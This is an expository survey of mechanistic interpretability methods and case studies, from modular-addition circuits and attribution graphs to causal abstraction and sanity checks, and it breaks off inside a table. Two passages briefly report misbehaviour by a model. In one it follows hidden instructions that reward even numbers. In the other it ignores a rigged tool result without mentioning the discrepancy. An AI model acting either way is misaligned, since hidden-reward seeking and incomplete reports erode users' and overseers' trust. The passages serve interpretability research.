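Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the mechanists' standards to neural networks ("XAI" means explainable AI). Rabiza proposes that researchers break a behaviour down into operations, find the part of the network that performs each one, and work out how the parts together produce the behaviour. They can then try to build a working model from what they have learned. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out to do all of this for a circuit that detects curves in images, including reimplementing its algorithm in a new network.

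### What each method can show

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, such as the entries in a token's vector. In probing, researchers record activations for many inputs and train a simple model called a probe, usually a weighted sum, to predict some property from them. If a probe can recover 54 from the activations while a network multiplies 27 by 32, the activations contain that number in an easily extracted form, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists representation among the concepts that this field has to handle carefully. Probing shows why, because "the network represents 54" could mean that an observer can find the number or that later steps depend on it.

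In ablation, researchers remove part of a network and test whether the network can still do a task. If it can't, the part was necessary. They can also ablate everything except a proposed circuit, and if the network still does the task, the circuit is sufficient. Setting an activation to zero can cause unintended damage, because later parts may rely on its usual value, so researchers often replace it with its average over many inputs. Like a brain injury, an ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does.

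Activation patching is more specific. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it while the network processes another input. If the network uses the school method, she could take the activation that holds the first row of 28 × 32, which is 56, and insert it during 27 × 32. The answer should change from 864 to 866, because 56 + 810 = 866. That would be good evidence that the network uses the activation as the first row.

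All these methods require researchers to choose which part to test, and single neurons are often a poor choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so if each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at a time. For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the dot product of the activations with its arrow is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero then leaves only the first feature. When two features are active at once, though, the dot product with each of their arrows is only 0.5.

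A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the dᵢ are learned directions, sometimes millions of them, and each fᵢ is zero or positive. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any one input. Researchers then label each direction by reading the texts on which it is most active. The method finds candidate features without anyone having to guess them in advance, but it takes an intervention to show that the network uses one.

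### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The behaviour to be explained is precisely defined, because there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and each has one right answer. The network trained on only 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised those and got most of the others wrong, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

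The network adds two numbers modulo 113 by turning each into an angle and adding the angles, at several frequencies, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. At frequency 14, the angle for a number is that number times 14/113 of a circle. The number 60 gives 840/113 circles, which is seven full turns and another 49/113, or 156.1°. The number 70 gives 242.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°. This is the angle for 17, the correct answer, since 60 + 70 − 113 = 17.

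The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine. Its attention heads (the operations that a layer's attention stage runs in parallel) and its neurons combine two angles using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 60 and 70 this is (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884), or 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The output matrix then gives each possible answer c the score

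cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the two numbers and w is 2π × 14/113. The score is 1 when c is 17. But 25 leaves the hand only 3.2° away from 17, so it scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network avoids such ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, for example, 17 and 25 leave the hand pointing in nearly opposite directions. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

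Nanda and colleagues found evidence for each step. The matrix that converts the neurons' activity into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

The interventions support this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 (ln 113) from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

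This explanation nearly meets all of the mechanists' standards. It identifies the parts, what each one does and how they are organised, and it correctly predicts the effects of interfering with them. It also helps explain the grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circuit developed gradually, well before the network improved on new pairs. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a part of training that shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised.

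The explanation is incomplete. A simple formula with a single frequency fit 79 of the 512 neurons poorly, and the explanation doesn't predict when the sudden improvement will occur. The network also did better after the researchers removed everything that isn't part of the algorithm, so the algorithm is a simplified description of what the network does. It explains the right answers, but explaining the small remaining errors would require the details it leaves out.

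Other networks have learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the explanation to multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found a mixture of all frequencies in networks that multiply, which suggested a different, less intelligible algorithm.

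The confusion came from how the researchers had labelled the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, we can write them as 3⁴ and 3⁵ and add the exponents. The result is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Once the numbers are labelled by their exponents, only a few frequencies are left, and we can see that the network multiplies by adding angles. A mechanism can therefore look unintelligible because someone has divided it up badly, like Franklin-Hall's neuron cut into quarters.

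### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary text rather than on a single task like modular addition. They wanted to explain how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of sentences like this.

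Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a type of patching that changes the signal along only one path through the network. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. They found a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", some of these heads detect that the name has already occurred. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes another group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

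A network turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit for "Mary" averaged 3.56 higher than the one for "John", and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1. Wang and colleagues used this gap to test the circuit in three ways.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone does as well as the whole network | The circuit achieved 87% of the network's gap |
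| Completeness | The circuit and the network still match after the same heads are removed from both | They matched well when heads were removed at random or by group, but a search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 87% of the original gap |
| Minimality | Every head in the circuit matters | Each head accounted for at least 1% of the original gap in some test |

The two 87% figures match by coincidence, and the second is evidence against the circuit. Wang and colleagues had already seen why it is hard to find a complete circuit. When they removed all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but the search shows that it is still incomplete.

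Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backups and without two heads that lower the score of the right name. Its gap was within 0.1 of the whole network's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit did better on faithfulness even though it leaves out heads that affect the answer, and its flaws showed up when random heads were removed.

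The circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 fail. If the network picks the name that hasn't been repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

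This explanation is best described as a mechanism sketch. Its attention heads do what Wang and colleagues say they do, but it leaves out the feed-forward stages, and GPT-2 can't do the task if all of those after the first are removed. Nobody had worked out what these later stages contribute. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the heads that suppress "John" attend where they do. Because their replacement sentences kept the grammar, the circuit explains how GPT-2 predicts one name over the other, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

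### Attribution graphs

In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the feed-forward stages instead of reconstructing an activation. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

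The team could then replace the feed-forward stages with these features to get a more readable model. For any one prompt, they added error terms to make its activations match Haiku's exactly, and they fixed the attention shares at the values they had in Haiku. The input to each feature t is then a simple sum over everything earlier that feeds into it:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. If a feature for "Dallas" has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for "Texas" is 0.4, it contributes 0.8. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group features with similar meanings.

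Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study particular prompts. Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised connection between the two cities or by working out the state first. The graph showed both a direct route and one through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as changing 864 to 866, and it shows that Haiku uses the intermediate step.

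They also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally with "habit". So a model that outputs one token at a time can plan ahead, although the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at.

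Haiku's addition is less tidy than the small network's. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works like a lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Children learn at school to carry the 1, but no feature does this. Ameisen and colleagues could check these features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled some when they looked only at examples of text. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Labels for features about less clear-cut subjects are probably even less reliable.

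Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The transcoder's average error in reconstructing Haiku's activity was 21.7%. The unreconstructed activity appears in a graph as error terms, which influence later features but have no inputs or labels of their own. In one representative graph from a smaller model, the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

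The graphs also leave out how the model determines what to attend to. When Haiku is given three options for the year the Second World War ended, it answers "B", for 1945. The graph shows a feature marking option B as correct, but not how Haiku identified it as correct.

A graph may even be wrong about the parts it includes, because the transcoder could reproduce Haiku's activity through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the readable model and the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed much more after further layers. The researchers therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test the important arrows in the original model.

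The Dallas experiment meets the mechanists' standards at a coarse level, since it shows which groups of features influence which. But it explains only a single word in response to a single prompt. A collection of graphs like the Dallas one is still far from the holistic explanations Kästner and Crook want, which would cover the whole organisation of a trained network and help us predict how it will behave in new situations.

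### Networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks to be easier to interpret from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the network was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

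In one of the tasks, the network has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has positive activity for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the text.

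This circuit may meet the mechanists' standards better than any other found in a network trained to predict text. Every node and connection has a known role, the circuit alone can do the task almost perfectly, and removing such circuits severely harms performance. However, the behavior it explains is tiny, and some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the code.

Another task was to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if it was a list within a list. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and uses two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would wrongly use one bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

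The researchers worked out how the network would handle a new case before they ran it, which is the kind of prediction Marr found missing in early AI.

The main drawback is that networks like these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The researchers closely studied only circuits that looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. They could explain only part of how a network remembers whether a variable holds text or a set.

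Researchers have begun to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary network, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the wrong mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

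### Translating activations into text

Some of the most striking results of 2026 come from a method that doesn't look for circuits at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of a language model. The first receives a single activation vector and describes it in words. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the vector. If h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average of all the vectors, their measure of success is

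1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same poem about the carrot. The descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in a description, had the second copy turn the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

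That experiment has a weakness, because a vector made from a text about mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but hidden instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting change in the vector to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had changed only the consequence of giving an even one. The effect was sensitive to small changes in the set-up, but it is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced Opus's choice.

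The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search for bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The training data explain how the fault arose, and the descriptions show what Opus was representing when it occurred, but neither shows the steps by which Opus switched languages.

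The descriptions often include false details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to verify. The copy of the model that writes the descriptions might also infer things that aren't in the activation.

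Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method non-mechanistic. Like a probe, it can suggest what information an activation contains, but it does not need a question chosen in advance. It cannot show which algorithm the network uses or how the network combines information across layers. In mechanists' terms, it describes the state of a part without identifying the activities that produced that state.

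Its best use may be to suggest where to look for a mechanism. In one test, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem, and they later influenced its reply more than the tool's result did. That explains why Opus ignored the tool, but not how it calculated 491.

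## How can a correct account of a mechanism be told from a merely convincing one?

Engineers can explain every part of an early microprocessor, so we can use one to check whether a method for finding explanations gives a convincing but wrong account. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

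Computer science students learn that such a chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, a circuit called an adder does the sum. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to anything like this description.

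| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Destroying one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needed, 1,565 that no game needed, and a few hundred that only some games needed | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | A few transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors have no direct connection with brightness |
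| Averaging the activity in a region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions, and one between two parts of the decoder | The two parts of the decoder work independently |
| Summarising all activity by six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

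Most of these findings are true. Some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong and not for Space Invaders. But calling one of them a Donkey Kong transistor would be a mistake, because it does some small job, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need.

The test put the methods at a disadvantage in one respect, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game and so the chip never used much of what it can do. They acknowledge that destroying transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also suggest that a researcher who understood binary numbers and looked for an adder might find one. That researcher would start with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation and test it, whereas the methods in the table are mostly used to collect facts before anyone forms a hypothesis.

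### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Wang and colleagues described a circuit that chooses between two names, and called it faithful because its outputs resembled those of the whole network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and propose a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets this standard to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer over a given range of inputs.

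Long multiplication and repeated addition both give 864 for 27 × 32. Either is a behaviourally faithful account of any machine that multiplies correctly, but only long multiplication is explanatorily faithful to a machine that uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network's internal computations contain one ideal explanation of what it does, which they call its ur-explanation. If they are right, there is always a fact about which of two rival accounts is closer to the truth.

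This definition lacks two things. A state of an algorithm might be "carry 1", while a network's activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so nobody can compare them without a translation. Matching states also don't show that the network uses them as the algorithm does. For example, a machine that repeatedly adds 27 passes through 54 and 810 but never adds them together. Causal abstraction adds a translation and a requirement about interventions.

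### A small example of causal abstraction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a formal account of causal abstraction that builds on definitions by Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and Atticus Geiger. It starts with an algorithm that has named variables, and a map τ that translates the network's states into values of those variables. In the simplest case, the translation has to satisfy

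τ(f(h)) = g(τ(h))

where h is a state of the network, f is the network's next stage of computation and g is the matching step of the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we let the network compute and then translate, or translate first and then follow the algorithm.

The match also has to survive interventions. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They choose a base input b and a source input s. In the algorithm, they run b but give one variable, v, the value it would have had on s. In the network, they also run b, but they copy in the activations hᵥ that correspond to v from a run on s. If F is the network's output and G is the algorithm's, the two match when

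F(b; hᵥ ← hᵥ(s)) = G(b; v ← v(s))

for every b, s and v, and also when several variables are changed at once. The proportion of swaps that come out equal is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, adapted here to use letters instead of lists of numbers, the input is four letters, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer for AABC is "no" because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Suppose a researcher has found a group of neurons that seems to matter. These neurons might encode whether the first pair matches, or only what the first letter is. She runs the network on AABC and replaces those neurons' activations with their activations from another input.

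| Source input | Answer if the neurons record a match | Answer if the neurons hold the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| DEFF | Yes | Yes |
| DDEF | No | Yes |

Of the two swaps, only the one from DDEF can separate the two hypotheses. The first pair in DDEF matches, as it does in AABC, so copying "match" changes nothing, while copying the letter D turns AABC into DABC, where neither pair matches. A researcher who used only sources like DEFF could report perfect accuracy for the wrong hypothesis.

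A network often spreads a variable over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore transform the activations with an invertible function φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and transform back. They usually restrict φ to something like a rotation and train it so that the swaps succeed as often as possible. Training φ makes the method practical, but it also means that researchers are searching for a function that makes their hypothesis look true.

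### Thousands of explanations for nine neurons or fewer

There may be many translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

There are several ways to compute XOR. A network might work out "at least one input is 1" and "both are 1", and then check that the first is true and the second false. Or it might work out "the first input but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and check whether either is true. A mechanistic explanation has to specify which method the network uses and where.

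Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for them in the network. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

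XOR is an easy test, though, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. A neuron's activity therefore falls into at most about four clusters, and there are many ways to label them 0 or 1. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer spurious explanations fit a network that computes more functions.

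The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. None of the networks had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Some of these circuits may differ only by a neuron that hardly matters. The two XOR algorithms are a more serious problem, because they are different explanations of how the network gets its answer, and the usual tests can't show which is correct.

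### When the translation does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

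These assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough φ can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, φ can produce an activation that makes the later layers output the desired answer. The network then seems to follow the algorithm even though φ has done the calculation.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on choosing between two names. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the interchange test gave 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves it.

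The maps' accuracy fell to a low level when the test used names that had not appeared in φ's training, so φ had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on other inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues gave an unusually complete explanation of how their network added numbers by turning them into angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some similar networks use a different method.

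On a 12-hour clock face, the number 2 is at 60° and the number 4 is at 120°. A network can add the two numbers by adding their angles to get 180°, the position of 6. Nanda and colleagues described this method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. A network can instead take the point halfway between 2 and 4, which lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5 also lies in that direction, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All pairs that add up to 6 on the clock face have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, so a network can find the answer by finding the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

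If w sets the size of the angles, the two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 2 and 4 but 0.5 for 1 and 5. For opposite numbers, such as 12 and 6, the midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet, and the method fails. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. One network got 32.8% of sums right when researchers left it with one circle, but 91.4% with three.

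Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the clock algorithm, but one that couldn't adjust its attention shares used the pizza algorithm. The second network's scores for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as the pizza formula predicts. With one circle left in place, that formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores.

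The clock formula accounted for 75% of the variation in the same scores. Before anyone had thought of the pizza algorithm, a researcher could easily have accepted the clock as the explanation and dismissed the rest as noise. The case is more encouraging than the XOR network in one way, because simple tests could tell the two algorithms apart once someone had described the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switched sharply between the algorithms when they gradually varied the strength of attention, so an explanation of one network can be wrong for another with a slightly different design.

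### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

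In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, descriptions of features from trained and random networks got similar scores.

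The features themselves differed: most of those in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. An autoencoder can correctly find a feature for a particular word in a random network, because the network still passes on information about the words it receives. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the network learned something.

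Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, which a good autoencoder should recover. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real networks, all four designs they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

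They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on the usual measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely researchers could use them to edit facts. In one restricted version, each feature's direction could turn up to 37° from its random starting point, which is more freedom than "near random" may suggest. Even so, the scores are close enough that a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

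The obvious safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the analysis explains the copy equally well, the original result is no evidence of a learned mechanism. Sutter and colleagues' perfect alignments fail this check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block of layers is random. These comparisons can show which part of the training or the network a result depends on.

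Such comparisons don't help when a trained network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, backup heads took over. Both sets of heads are part of how the network works, so looking for a single pathway would be a mistake. More specific interventions, such as removing both sets at once, can show how the two sets depend on each other.

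### Narrowing the choice

One way to exclude spurious explanations is to allow only simple translations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if φ has to be linear. In one Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own ability to choose the right name, as it should in a good test. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so some of their accuracy may come from the maps themselves. Researchers have also found evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The restriction is reasonable where there is independent evidence that a feature is linear.

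Another way is to test whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens on new inputs. The flexible maps failed this test on new names. Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse network counts brackets passed a harder version, since it predicted a mistake on long lists before the researchers had seen it. Many accounts may fit the data used to find them, but few wrong ones are likely to predict an unexpected error.

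Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also cover all of the network's states, and that if it leaves out some components, there should be causal evidence that they make no difference. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because a rival with one extra neuron could still be correct.

Some explanations that seem to compete are compatible because they describe a network at different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers,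 such as every fourth number, and the groups together favour only one. The two kinds of network therefore use the same algorithm at this level and different ones at the level of angles and midpoints. A difference in level can't reconcile the explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for whether two networks work in the same way that doesn't require anyone to say what that way is. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. If a second network works in the same way, the first network's activations should be no more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Let p be the proportion of comparisons in which the variant is closer.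 Their score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |2p − 1|

It is 1 when the variant is closer half the time, as in a coin toss, and 0 when the variant is always closer.

They first tried this on networks they had written by hand, so they knew how each one worked. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list and two counted. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods.

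They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing between two names, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. But they would first need to find a circuit in each network to know which parts they can safely alter. The test also relies on linear comparisons of activations, so it still depends on the choice of translation.

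### Proofs as a measure of explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use mathematical proof to measure how good an explanation is. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

The researchers found that the network relies mainly on attention. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would, and the network copies what it attends to. The 12 gets about 80% of the attention when the input is 12, 10, 10 and 10, but only about 53% when the input is 12, 11, 11 and 11.

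To test this account, they wrote programs that take a network's weights and calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, b, together with a proof that

b ≤ the network's true accuracy

for any weights. Someone who knows nothing about how the network works can still get a perfect guarantee by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Someone who does no work at all can guarantee 0%. An explanation is useful to the extent that it allows a much shorter proof without weakening the guarantee too much.

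For example, the researchers found that the order of the numbers hardly matters to these networks. A proof can therefore assume the worst order for each set of numbers and skip the others. They also showed that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on related inputs with four.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
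| Nothing; it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
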